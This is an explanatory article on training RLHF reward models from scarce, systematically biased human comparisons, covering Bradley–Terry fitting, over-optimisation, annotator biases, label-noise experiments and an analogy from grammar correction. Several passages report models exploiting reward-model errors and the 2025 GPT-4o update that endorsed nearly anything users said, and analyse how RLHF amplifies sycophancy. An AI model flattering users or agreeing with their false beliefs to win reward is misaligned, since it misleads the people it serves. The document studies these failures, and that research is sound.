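# Training reward models from scarce, systematically biased human annotations

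## How reward models learn from human comparisons

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number scoring how good the response is. It learns to score from human judgments. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, use reward models for qualities that no program can check, such as whether an explanation is clear or a story is engaging. The wider method, in which a language model trains on a reward model's scores, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

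The judgments usually come as comparisons, in which an annotator reads a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. Lambert explains in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF that this format is used mainly because judging is much easier than writing, and someone who could not write a good answer can often still recognise one. The judgment is only relative, so when both responses are wrong, the annotator picks the one that is less wrong.

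### The training steps

Developers start with a language model that already follows instructions, give it a prompt, and sample two responses. The responses differ because the model draws its words at random from a probability distribution. An annotator chooses one. Many annotation forms also ask how strong the preference is, but developers usually reduce the answer to a plain choice before training. Once they have enough comparisons, they train the reward model, typically for one pass because further passes tend to overfit. In *Lecture 2* of the same course, Lambert describes the usual design as a language model with one added layer that converts its internal state at the end of a response into a single number.

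Developers can then use the scores in several ways. In reinforcement learning, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. To keep the language model near its starting point, developers add a penalty that grows with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from the original ones. In rejection sampling, which is simpler, developers generate perhaps 10 to 30 responses per prompt and fine-tune the language model on the top-scoring ones. In best-of-N selection, the system generates N responses to a user's prompt and returns the highest-scoring one, without changing either model.

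### The Bradley–Terry model

To get from choices to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. Nearly all of them use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. Each item has a positive strength p, and a judge prefers item 1 to item 2 with probability p₁ / (p₁ + p₂). A neural network produces scores that can be negative as well as positive, so the reward-model version writes each strength as p = e^r, where r is the score. Dividing top and bottom by e^r₁ gives

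P(response 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂),

where σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Only the difference r₁ − r₂ matters. This difference is the margin, and adding the same constant to every score leaves it unchanged.

A margin of 0 means an annotator is equally likely to prefer either response. A margin of 1.1 means a 75% chance that the annotator prefers response 1, or odds of three to one. Adding margins multiplies the odds, so a margin of 2.2 means odds of nine to one, or a 90% chance.

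Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. For each comparison the loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

Suppose the reward model scores response 1 higher than response 2 by 1.1, which corresponds to a predicted 75% chance that an annotator will choose response 1. If the annotator does, the loss is −log 0.75, about 0.29, and training widens the margin a little. If the annotator chooses response 2, the loss is −log 0.25, about 1.39, and training pushes the margin down three times as hard. These updates balance when annotators choose response 1 75% of the time, so training settles at a margin of 1.1. The only information the loss uses about the quality of the responses is which one annotators chose, not why. If they pick a longer response over a more accurate one often enough, the reward model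 learns to score the longer one higher because doing so lowers the loss.

The formula also simplifies how people choose. It gives each response one number, so it cannot represent a cycle in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. It also assumes that preferences stay constant, but Lambert points out that they drift during labelling and depend on framing. He calls the formula a useful approximation that worked in early RLHF and remained in use.

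### Why optimisation magnifies errors

Reinforcement learning and best-of-N selection both search for responses that the reward model scores highly. A response can score highly either because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and a search that relies only on the score will find both kinds. Errors on a few responses can therefore do harm once the scores are used to select or train on responses.

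Suppose a reward model's score is the sum of a response's true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest-scoring of 16 responses has an expected score of about 2.5, half of which is error. The model therefore overrates that response by about 1.25 on average, even though its errors average zero across all responses. Selection still helps in this mild case, because the chosen response's true quality is also about 1.25 above the mean on average. But if very large errors are more common than very high quality, the top score in a large enough pool will be mostly error.

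In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a language model's responses are optimised more strongly against a learned reward model. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human annotators. They trained a separate reward model on its labels, then used the gold model to grade the responses that scored well on the learned one. As the language model moved away from its starting point, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the learned reward model's score kept rising. This effect, called over-optimisation, occurred under both reinforcement learning and best-of-N selection.

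Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting. An overfitted model scores well on its training examples but badly on new ones under the same measure, whereas an over-optimised model scores higher even on new prompts, but the measure itself is imperfect. Over-optimisation typically produces long, confident-sounding answers that are no more helpful than short ones, or strings of rare words that happen to raise the score.

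On 25 April 2025, OpenAI shipped an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that endorsed nearly anything users told it. The company withdrew the update three days later. Lambert says in *Lecture 9* that the training run had looked good on OpenAI's own metrics. Preference data that rewards supportive answers over accurate ones can reinforce this tendency to agree with users.

More comparisons make a reward model more accurate and let developers search harder before quality falls, but the returns diminish quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an upper limit on the gain in true quality. In units of the standard deviation of quality, it is

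gain ≤ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where M is the number of comparisons, K is the permitted KL divergence, and p is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. The reasoning behind the M term is simple. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, so the data can at best identify the finest of about 2M random draws, and the expected maximum of m draws from a normal distribution grows only like √(2 log m). The K term works the same way for the search. It follows that K should grow in step with log M, since a tighter limit wastes information and a looser one invites over-optimisation.

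To test the dependence on M, the number of comparisons, the experiments used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human annotators. Smaller reward models were trained on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons, then used for best-of-N selection with N up to 8,192. The peak gain in true quality closely followed √(log M), which grows by a factor of about 1.4 as M grows 500-fold. The flattening is better established than the exact curve, because log M fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model (R² of 0.990, against 0.992 for √(log M)).

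Their labels were either exact or subject to random noise, but people's errors are often systematic. Lambert lists several biases that pass from annotators into models, including preferences for long responses, certain formatting, flattery, and appealing openings. When annotators share such a bias, the reward model learns it more precisely from extra comparisons, which gives the search a consistent error to exploit.

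### Why good labels are scarce

In the textbook's chapter on preference data, Lambert describes teams spending hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars on careful annotation. A small contract with a data vendor costs around $500,000 and might deliver weekly batches over six weeks, and the buyer often discards much of the early batches while it refines the instructions. Vendors are short of qualified people, so buyers must book work in mathematics or coding weeks ahead. Comparisons work best when the responses come from the model in training or a closely related one, so a new model needs new comparisons. Many teams replace human labels entirely with judgments from language models.

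*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an openly released dataset from the chip maker NVIDIA that shows how much work careful human labelling takes. Three to five annotators judged each comparison independently and wrote a sentence or two justifying each verdict. Annotators needed a relevant degree for science questions, work experience in software for coding questions, and fluency in the language for non-English questions. More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions took part. The average comparison has about 2,600 characters of preceding conversation and two responses of about 1,700 characters each, or roughly 1,000 English words in all. Reading that takes four minutes at 250 words a minute, not counting time to check facts. Three readings of every comparison in the dataset would take some 8,000 hours.

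Checking answers adds to the work of annotation. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), annotators had to use a search engine when a verdict depended on facts and have code run when it depended on whether the code worked. Even small expert projects can lose much of the data they collect. *Omni-Reward* (2025) describes a benchmark labelled by three doctoral students in computer science, who discarded 23% of the items because the criteria for judging them were invalid and a further 15% because the annotators disagreed.

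Expert labels also contain errors. Wang and colleagues report very high agreement between annotators (a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect), but they measured it after keeping only the three verdicts that agreed best on each comparison and dropping comparisons where even those three were far apart. This filtering removes careless verdicts but cannot remove a mistake that all the annotators share.

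### Trusted labels and cheap data

Cheaper labels can come from online votes or language models. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, one of those used in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), infers preferences from votes on the discussion site Reddit. It counts a comment as better than another if it was posted later but still scored higher. Language models supply far more labels. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) trains on a mixture whose largest component, UltraFeedback, has labels from OpenAI's GPT-4. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) combines human-labelled sets with machine-generated pairs, and Liu and colleagues use a small human-verified set to guide language models as they work through a much larger public collection.

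Some datasets include both expert and crowdworker labels for the same comparisons. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses one of these, MultiPref, in which two crowdworkers and two experts with graduate degrees in the relevant field judged every comparison.

The table gives the sizes of these datasets, all of which researchers released or used in 2025 or 2026.

| Dataset | Where the labels come from | Comparisons |
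|---|---|---|
| Omni-RewardBench, in *Omni-Reward* | three doctoral students | 3,725 |
| MultiPref, in *ResponseRank* | two experts and two crowdworkers each | 10,461 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, from Wang and colleagues | three to five screened annotators each | 40,476 |
| Reward-model data in *Nemotron-Cascade* | human labels plus generated pairs | 82,000 |
| Experimental set from Aouad and colleagues | a 70-billion-parameter reward model | 300,000 |
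| UltraFeedback, in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* | GPT-4 | 340,025 |
| Stanford Human Preferences | Reddit votes | 385,000 |
| SynPref-40M, from Liu and colleagues | public data, mostly machine-checked | 40 million (26 million after curation) |

Machine labels have errors too. Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4 as a judge agreed with the reference answers on only 86.0% of RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, and that it favours its own responses and those of models trained to write like it. Newer judges are stronger, but a reward model trained on any judge's labels also learns that judge's biases. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists in 2025, even though they had access to the strongest language models, and Wang and colleagues take this as a sign of the specialists' value.

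A developer training a reward model therefore has two sources of labels. One is n trusted labels, which are expensive and which the developer treats as correct. The other is N cheap labels from a biased source, with N much larger than n (and unrelated to the N in best-of-N). If HelpSteer3-Preference were the trusted set and the curated part of SynPref-40M the cheap one, N would be about 640 times n. The gap can be even wider, since *Limited Preference Data?* (Tao, Du and Li, 2025) studies reward models that start from just 1,000 human comparisons.

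Training a reward model on the n trusted labels alone leaves out most of what users ask. Training on the N cheap labels covers far more but builds in the bias of their source. Pooling the two hardly helps, because the cheap labels outnumber the trusted ones 640 to 1. The trusted labels would have to be used differently, such as to measure where and how often the cheap labels are wrong. Researchers in automatic grammar correction met a similar problem, with few annotated texts and almost unlimited correct prose. The question is whether a model can learn the errors in the cheap labels from a few trusted ones.

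## Random error, systematic error and disagreement

Whether a few trusted labels can expose the errors in many cheap ones depends on the kind of error. An annotator who clicks on the wrong response by accident makes a random error. One who favours confident prose even when its facts are wrong makes a systematic error. Two equally careful annotators can also disagree because one wants a quick answer and the other a thorough one.

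A label is an error if it differs from the true preference, the verdict that is correct by the standard the developer wants the reward model to learn. The accidental click is a random error, a wrong label whose probability does not depend on the content of the comparison. Such clicks favor long and short responses, or true and false ones, equally often. The taste for confident prose causes systematic errors, which are wrong labels whose probability depends on the content, the annotator or the conditions, so that the errors push in a consistent direction. This taste produces a wrong label only when the worse response sounds more confident, so the errors always favor the more confident response. The two careful annotators are an example of disagreement. Each label is right by the annotator's own standard, and neither counts as an error until the developer decides which standard the reward model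 should learn.

The same habit can cause random or systematic errors, depending on how the annotation task is set up. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes a 1977 experiment in which Nisbett and Wilson laid out four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody gave position as a reason. If an annotation form always put one model's responses on the right, this habit would cause a systematic error in that model's favour. Shuffling the positions makes the error random with respect to content, but it cannot do the same for a preference about length or tone, because those are part of the response itself.

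Labels alone often cannot show whether a split among annotators comes from random error, systematic error or disagreement. Suppose 100 annotators compare two responses and 60 choose the longer one. The longer response may be better, and the other 40 annotators chose the shorter one by mistake. The shorter response may be better, and length misled the 60 who chose the longer one. Or 60 annotators may prefer detail and 40 brevity, in which case there may be no single correct answer. In all three cases, the Bradley–Terry model fits the same margin of log(60/40), or about 0.41, in favour of the longer response.

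### A taste for length

Suppose every comparison has one longer and one shorter response. In half of the comparisons, the longer response is better, and annotators err 10% of the time. In the other half, the shorter response is better, but annotators favor length, so they err 60% of the time. The overall error rate is 35%.

If annotators instead erred 35% of the time on every comparison, they would choose the better response 65% of the time whatever its length. The fitted margin would be log(0.65/0.35), about 0.62, in favour of the better response. This holds more generally. If error-free annotators would choose a response with probability p, and a share e of all labels flips at random, annotators choose it with probability

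p_observed = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p.

As long as e is below one half, this is above 50% exactly when p is. Random error therefore shrinks every margin but, given enough data, preserves every ordering.

Annotators' preference for longer responses has a different effect. When the longer response is better, they choose it 90% of the time, and the fitted margin in its favour is log 9, about 2.2. When the shorter response is better, they still choose the longer one 60% of the time, which gives the longer one a fitted margin of 0.41. The fitted model therefore scores the longer response higher in every comparison and is wrong in half of them. The annotators' overall error rate is only 35%, but the model's ordering depends on whether they are wrong more than half the time on a given kind of comparison.

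Developers normally check a reward model on labels held out of training, but here the wrong model scores higher on that check.

| Reward model | Matches labels where longer is better | Matches labels where shorter is better | Matches all held-out labels | Matches true preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always scores the longer response higher | 90% | 60% | 75% | 50% |
| Always scores the better response higher | 90% | 40% | 65% | 100% |

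The held-out labels come from the same annotators and reflect the same preference for length, so the biased model predicts them better. A larger test set only makes the developer more confident that 75% beats 65%. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) also argues that, in reward-model evaluation in general, agreement with held-out labels cannot reveal a bias that the whole pool of annotators shares.

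Collecting more labels per comparison does not correct a bias toward length either. With a uniform 35% error rate, a majority vote of five annotators is wrong about 24% of the time, and a vote of 25 about 6%. When annotators favor length, a vote of five is wrong in 68% of the comparisons where the shorter response is better, and a vote of 25 in 85%. Voting removes nearly all the errors in the other half, where the longer response is better, but the overall error rate is still 35% with five voters. It rises to 42% with 25 and approaches 50% as more are added. A developer who knew the individual error rates for the two halves, 60% and 10%, could undo the distortion, but those rates cannot be worked out from the annotators' labels alone.

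### Confident prose and unnoticed mistakes

Length is easy to measure, but finding out whether a tone misleads people about the facts also requires judgments from someone who has checked those facts. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) reports an early experiment of this kind. Five language models answered the same prompts under hidden instructions, some to sound cautious and uncertain and others to sound authoritative. Separate groups of crowdworkers scored the overall quality of 1,500 responses, marked particular kinds of error, and rated assertiveness and complexity. The researchers then checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves.

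Crowdworkers missed many factual errors and many contradictions of the prompt, more often in assertive responses and less often in cautious ones. Tone could even reverse the ranking of responses by factual errors. Crowdworkers reported more errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer, apparently because the cautious responses were shorter and made fewer claims. The crowdworkers' errors are systematic because the chance of a wrong mark depends on how the response sounds.

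The researchers acknowledge that their own marks are an imperfect reference because they knew what they were testing. Their other main result, that overall quality scores correlated with assertiveness (0.68) and complexity (0.53), is harder to interpret because good responses may tend to sound assured. The error marks are stronger evidence because the instructions set the responses' tone and the checks gave a separate estimate of their factual accuracy.

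An annotator can also notice a mistake and give it little weight. In a separate experiment, Hosking and colleagues compared overall scores for 900 responses with marks for ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, while factual errors and contradictions of the prompt lowered it much less. Crowdworkers also had trouble judging one quality at a time. When the researchers inserted a response the same model had written for a different prompt, crowdworkers rightly marked it as irrelevant but also as less factual, even though its facts did not depend on the prompt.

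Hosking and colleagues also compared models and found that Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models of the same rated quality. They call this finding preliminary because the models differed in many ways besides RLHF. The models are all from 2023, so the error rates are out of date.

### Errors and disagreements in one public dataset

In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) tried to find out how much of the conflict in real preference data is error. They studied Anthropic-HH, a dataset of about 160,000 comparisons that the AI company Anthropic released in 2022, with one part about helpfulness and another about harmlessness. They scored each comparison with eight reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench, and counted how many models' rankings matched the human label. For 7.1%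 of the comparisons, none did, and for a further 18.7%, only one to three did. Together, these comparisons make up about 26% of the dataset, including 39% of the harmlessness part and 21% of the helpfulness part.

These eight models are not a source of trusted labels, because if they share a bias, a correct human label that conflicts with it will look like an error. Yeh and colleagues therefore had three people relabel 160 comparisons, 40 from each of four levels of agreement. The new annotators could rate both responses as good or both as bad, and they explained their choices. From these 480 annotations, the researchers identified six sources of unreliability.

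The table gives the share of each source in three groups of comparisons: those where all eight reward models and most of the new annotators rejected the label, those where most of the new annotators called both responses bad, and those where the new annotators were divided. The last column shows how each source fits the distinction between error and disagreement.

| Source of unreliability | Label rejected | Both bad | Annotators divided | Kind |
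|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear mislabelling | 64% | 0% | 2% | error, random or systematic |
| Highly subjective question | 6% | 0% | 28% | disagreement |
| Different criteria | 6% | 25% | 29% | disagreement |
| Different thresholds | 6% | 0% | 37% | disagreement |
| Both responses harmful | 9% | 39% | 0% | no good choice |
| Both responses false or irrelevant | 9% | 36% | 4% | no good choice |

Some labels are clearly wrong. When one user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, the original annotator preferred a response that suggested asking the dog over one that suggested a bed, a pillow and toys. But only 7.1% of labels were rejected by all eight reward models, so clear mislabelling in that group makes up less than 5% of the dataset, an estimate based on at most 40 relabelled comparisons. Where the new annotators were divided, 94% of the disagreement came from subjective questions, different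 criteria or different thresholds. For instance, one annotator might like a response that asks a follow-up question, while another wants a direct answer. A developer who "corrected" all of the disputed 26% would overwrite many legitimate preferences.

When both responses in a pair are bad and the form allows only two answers, annotators have to choose arbitrarily or rely on details that do not matter, such as a polite opening. Arbitrary choices add random error, but if many annotators rely on the same detail, the errors become systematic. Yeh and colleagues recommend adding a "both are bad" option so that developers can remove these pairs.

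*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) examined the same dataset through a reward model trained on it. After training, the model still scored the rejected response higher in 26% of comparisons. GPT-4 Turbo, prompted to assess helpfulness and harmlessness, agreed with the human label in 86% of the comparisons where the reward model had matched that label both before and after training on the dataset, but in only 34% of those where the reward model had contradicted it both times. The small reward model's limited capacity would not explain why an unrelated language model also failed to support those labels, but bad labels or a preference shared by the two models would.

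The choice of test labels affects how much cleaning the data appears to help. Yeh and colleagues reversed the labels that all eight reward models contradicted and dropped the low-agreement comparisons from the harmlessness part. They then trained a language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Training on the original data gave 72% accuracy, and training on the cleaned data gave 83%, each on its own test set. If the cleaned test labels also follow the reward models' judgments, some of that gain would appear even if the cleaning had replaced one bias with another. GPT-4o's ratings provide more independent support, although they have their own biases. GPT-4o rated the responses of the model trained on cleaned data as at least as good as those of the model trained on the original data for 77 of 100 prompts.

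### Reversals that annotators do not notice

Wu tested whether annotators would catch an incorrectly recorded choice when asked to look at it again. The study recruited 50 people from Prolific, a website where researchers pay participants, and each judged 20 comparisons from Anthropic-HH. After four of these comparisons, the next page showed the response the participant had rejected, presented it as the one they had chosen, and asked why they thought it was better.

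Participants objected in 18 of the 200 cases, so 91% of the swaps went undetected. Psychologists call this choice blindness, and earlier experiments found it with photographs of faces and moral opinions. In one case, a participant had picked an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page then showed the other response, which called Lucifer a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the sun and moon, and the participant praised its accuracy.

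The 91% is not an error rate for labels. Participants had made a real choice before the swap, and the page did not let them compare the two responses again. Their written reasons suggest that many retained some memory of that choice:

- In 69 cases the reasons fitted the response that the participant had originally chosen.
- In 42 cases they fitted the substitute.
- In 71 cases they were too vague to fit either.

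The result suggests that a developer cannot count on annotators to notice a reversed label when they review it. The participants' choices before any swap are better evidence about reliability. These choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The dataset's creators had reported 63% agreement between researchers and annotators. Agreement this low can come from error or from different standards.

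Language models that act as judges have a similar weakness. Wu told fifteen of them, mostly released in 2024 and 2025, that they had chosen the response they had rejected. Nine accepted this in no more than 1.5% of trials. But when Wu expressed a strong preference for the other response and asked them to reconsider, the median of thirteen models switched its choice in 91.4% of trials. (A coding error spoiled this test for the other two.) Changing a label in response to a hint in the prompt is another systematic error that depends on the conditions.

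### Adding errors on purpose

Wu also trained reward models on Anthropic-HH after swapping a known share of the labels. The added errors, at least, could then be identified without guessing. The models had 86 million and 2 billion parameters, while developers typically use 7 billion or more.

When the swaps were random, the average margin shrank quickly, falling by half once 16% of labels were wrong for the smaller model and 33% for the larger. Accuracy on the unswapped test labels fell only slightly at first. For the smaller model, it dropped by 0.9 percentage points at 10% swaps, 2.5 points at 20% and 4.5 points at 30%, and reached the level of guessing only at 50%.

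The formula for random error predicts much the same pattern of smaller margins and nearly steady accuracy, which Wu presents as damage that the usual test fails to detect. Random swaps halve the fitted margin when 23% of labels are wrong in a comparison that would split annotators 75 to 25, and when 19% are wrong in one that would split them 90 to 10. In both cases, the responses stay in the same order. This pattern therefore does not by itself mean that the reward model ranks responses badly. However, with 30% of labels swapped, the smaller model ranked the two responses in the opposite order from the model trained on unswapped labels in 20% of test comparisons.

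The more informative experiment kept the share of wrong labels at 30% but changed which ones were wrong. Wu flipped every label in either the 30% of comparisons with the largest margins or the 30% with the smallest, where the two responses were hardest to tell apart. Flipping the large-margin labels reversed 23% of the smaller model's verdicts, leaving most of the signal intact. Flipping the small-margin labels reversed 40% and nearly destroyed the signal. By comparison, swapping half of all labels at random, which leaves no information in them, reversed 44%.

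As in the length example, the average error rate doesn't show where the errors fall. Every label in the targeted comparisons was wrong, so the reward model learned the wrong verdict there, and more labels with the same errors would only have reinforced it. Real annotators are unlikely to get every close comparison wrong, so the treatment is harsher than practice. Wu's evidence that close comparisons are especially vulnerable also comes from language-model judges, which accepted a false account of their choice more readily when their preference was weak.

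Wu then used the reward models trained on randomly swapped labels for best-of-N selection, with up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and graded the selected responses with the reward model trained on unswapped labels. The gain from selection shrank as the share of swapped labels grew, from 0.335 points with none swapped to roughly zero at 50%. Even at 50%, the scores that each reward model gave its own selections kept rising with N. The highest of 64 scores cannot be lower than the highest of the first 32, so a rising score is not evidence that the responses improved.

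The grader in this test was trained on the original human labels, including any biases they contain, so the test measures the harm from added errors but cannot detect harm from errors already there. One such bias may be a preference for longer responses, since even the model trained on unswapped labels scored them somewhat higher. The half-swapped labels contained no information about quality, yet the model trained on them still tended to rank responses by length, with a rank correlation of 0.39.

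### A shift in ratings that did little harm

An experiment by Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, seems to contradict all this. They trained reward models on HelpSteer2, a predecessor of HelpSteer3-Preference. Its annotators rated each comparison on a seven-level scale, from −3 (strongly against a given response) to +3 (strongly in its favour), with 0 for a tie. Besides the scores, the reward model learned cut-off points that divide the range of possible margins into seven intervals, one for each level.

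Afsharrad and colleagues then corrupted between 25% and 100% of the ratings with what they call systematic shift noise. Average accuracy on RewardBench stayed between 0.808 and 0.846, compared with 0.843 for clean ratings, and was highest when every rating was shifted. They conclude that the learned cut-off points absorb systematic biases.

The kind of shift explains the result better. Each affected rating moved one level up or down with equal probability, regardless of what the responses contained. Except at the ends of the scale, these movements average out to zero. Even when every rating was shifted, no clear preference was reversed, because a one-level shift turns +1 into either 0 or +2. Despite its name, this is a mild random error by the definitions used here.

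Their other treatment replaced ratings with levels drawn at random, and this did reverse verdicts. For any clear preference, three of the seven levels indicate the opposite preference, so replacing half of the ratings reverses about 21% of clear preferences. RewardBench accuracy fell to 0.757 when half of the ratings were replaced and to 0.532, close to guessing, when all of them were.

A bias towards longer responses would have a different effect. If annotators shifted every rating two levels towards the longer response, a slight preference for the shorter response would always become a slight preference for the longer one. The cut-off points cannot correct this because they are the same for every comparison, while the direction of the shift depends on which response is longer. The experiment shows that a reward model can tolerate annotators who are imprecise about how strongly they prefer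 a response, but it does not show how well the method works when errors depend on content.

### When annotators share a bias

Many of the annotators' biases would cancel out if they pointed in different directions, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that shared working conditions may push them in the same direction. Annotators often work for the same few vendors under the same schedules, and some spend long periods reading distressing material. The researchers propose that people under sustained strain may come to prefer responses that offer immediate comfort and unconditional approval.

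The paper proposes a mathematical model, five predictions and a pilot study, but contains no new measurements. Most of the evidence it cites for strain comes from content moderation, where workers screen harmful posts, rather than from preference labelling. The pilot would look for the predicted style in the responses of public models, so it could not show that annotators' states had caused that style.

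Suppose a share f of labels comes from annotators under strain, and strain raises the probability of choosing the comforting response by δ. The overall probability of choosing that response then rises by f × δ. With the illustrative values f = 0.20 and δ = 0.15, an even split becomes 53 to 47, and the margin shifts by 0.12. Collecting more labels does not remove this shift, even if every annotator works independently.

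Correlation between annotators makes their average less precise without shifting its expected value. If 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, they provide only as much information as about 48 independent annotators. A developer can improve precision by spreading the work over more groups, but this reduces a shared bias only if the new groups lack it.

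### How optimisation strengthens the bias

Training a language model against the score can enlarge the effect of a margin as small as 0.12. Under the ideal form of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, a margin of m between two responses multiplies the odds of producing the higher-scoring one over the other by e^(βm), where β, the strength of optimisation, is one divided by the weight of the penalty. At β = 10, a margin of 0.12 multiplies the odds by 3.3.

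In the length example, when the shorter response is better, the fitted reward is still higher for the longer one, by log 1.5, so optimisation multiplies the odds of the longer one by 1.5^β. If the language model starts out equally likely to give either, it gives the longer, worse response 60% of the time at β = 1, matching the annotators' error rate. It does so 88% of the time at β = 5 and 98% at β = 10. Best-of-N selection has a similar effect. If the reward model scores every long response above every short one, best-of-4 returns a short response only when all four are short, which happens one time in sixteen.

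Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the general condition and apply it to sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. Take a prompt that conveys such a belief, and let p be the probability that the original language model agrees with it. Let m₁ be the average of e^(βr) over the agreeing responses, where r is the reward model's score, m₀ the same average over the responses that do not agree, and Z the average over all responses. Optimisation then changes the probability of agreement by

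p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z.

Sycophancy on that prompt rises exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. When optimisation is weak, this means sycophancy rises if agreeing responses score higher on average than the others. When optimisation is strong, comparing these averages can give the wrong answer, because a few agreeing responses with very high scores can outweigh many ordinary ones. If the original model almost never agrees with the false belief, p(1 − p) is close to zero and there is little sycophancy to amplify.

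Optimisation strengthens a gap that already exists in the scores. Shapira and colleagues trace this gap to the annotators and show that a single measure of their bias towards agreement predicts whether the learned score will favour agreement. They added such bias to the preference data in different ways, using several models and datasets. Gaps in favour of agreement were common, and they changed the language model's behaviour in every setup tested. Measuring the gap requires prompts already known to contain false beliefs, because annotators who reward agreement will also reward it in the held-out labels.

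## Error statistics and adapted priors in grammar correction

Researchers in automatic grammar correction measured systematic errors in English written by non-native speakers, and they needed little annotated text to do it. A learner may write "a passion to what he does" where a native speaker would write "for". A spelling checker cannot catch this mistake because "to" is a real word, so a program has to judge the word by the sentence around it.

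Rozovskaya, Roth and Sammons (2017), in *Adapting to Learner Errors with Minimal Supervision*, describe a choice between two kinds of training data. Text by native writers is easy to get and almost always correct, so it shows which words fit which contexts, but it contains no learner errors. Annotated learner text shows both what the learner wrote and what would have been correct, but someone has to correct it by hand. For prepositions, the researchers had roughly 20 billion native examples and 32,699 annotated learner examples, which serve as the trusted labels.

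### The writer's own word

A program trained only on native text ignores the preposition on the page, predicts which of the common prepositions best fits the context, and flags an error if the writer used a different one. This discards useful evidence, because learners are usually right. In *Training Paradigms for Correcting Errors in Grammar and Usage*, Rozovskaya and Roth (2010) point out that learners use about 90% of articles ("a", "the" or none) correctly, while the best programs that chose articles from context alone were right 85–87% of the time. A program that overruled the writer at every disagreement could therefore make the text worse.

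They give a formula for the share of words that are wrong after correction:

error rate after = b(P + R − 2PR) / P,

where b is the error rate before correction, precision P is the share of the program's changes that are right, and recall R is the share of errors that it fixes. The formula adds the errors that remain, b(1 − R), to the new ones. The program makes bR/P changes for every word it examines, and a share 1 − P of them are wrong. (This assumes that each wrong change spoils a correct word.) The result is lower than b only if P is above one half, whatever the recall. A program that is right about fewer than half of its changes does more harm than doing nothing.

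A simple remedy is for the program to change a word only when it is very confident. But a single confidence threshold treats every alternative to the writer's word the same, although learners confuse some pairs of words far more often than others. Another remedy is to train the model on annotated learner text, with the writer's word as an input. The model can then learn which confusions are common, but it also has to learn everything about context from the same few examples.

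Today's language models have a similar weakness. In *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, Karpo and Chernodub (2026) found that when a prompt asks only for corrected grammar, language models also rewrite phrases that were already correct. Telling the models to make minimal edits improved the scores of most of those tested. With more elaborate prompts, the best of these models came close to the best single model fine-tuned for the task. Such systems have long overtaken Rozovskaya and colleagues' classifiers, but those classifiers show more plainly how a few annotations can supply the error statistics that a large body of correct text lacks.

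### Counting errors in a small sample

The method relies on the fact that errors take far fewer statistics to describe than contexts do. Almost any phrase can surround a preposition, so modeling context requires statistics on an enormous number of phrases. In *Algorithm Selection and Model Adaptation for ESL Correction Tasks*, Rozovskaya and Roth (2011) found that only 4% of the five-word sequences around prepositions in learners' essays also occurred in a corpus of native text with 10 million prepositions, and 28% in a web collection drawn from a trillion words. By contrast, a table of 12 rows and 12 columns is enough to describe the errors for the 12 most frequent prepositions, and the table for articles has only nine cells.

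Rozovskaya and colleagues filled in these tables, called confusion matrices, from a corpus of 1,244 exam essays by learners with 16 first languages. They set aside 244 essays for testing and used the other 1,000 for the counts. For each preposition, they recorded the word the learner wrote and the word the annotator considered correct. They then divided each pair's count by the total count for its correct word. For instance, "on" was correct 1,829 times, and learners wrote "in" instead about 139 of those times, or 7.6%.

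The table shows four of the rows. Each row gives how often learners wrote each word, as a percentage of the cases where the word on the left was correct.

| Correct word (times correct) | Wrote "on" | Wrote "in" | Wrote "at" | Wrote "for" | Wrote another |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| on (1,829) | 85.2 | 7.6 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| in (6,274) | 4.0 | 92.4 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| at (2,898) | 1.1 | 7.6 | 88.9 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
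| for (4,034) | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 93.9 | 5.1 |

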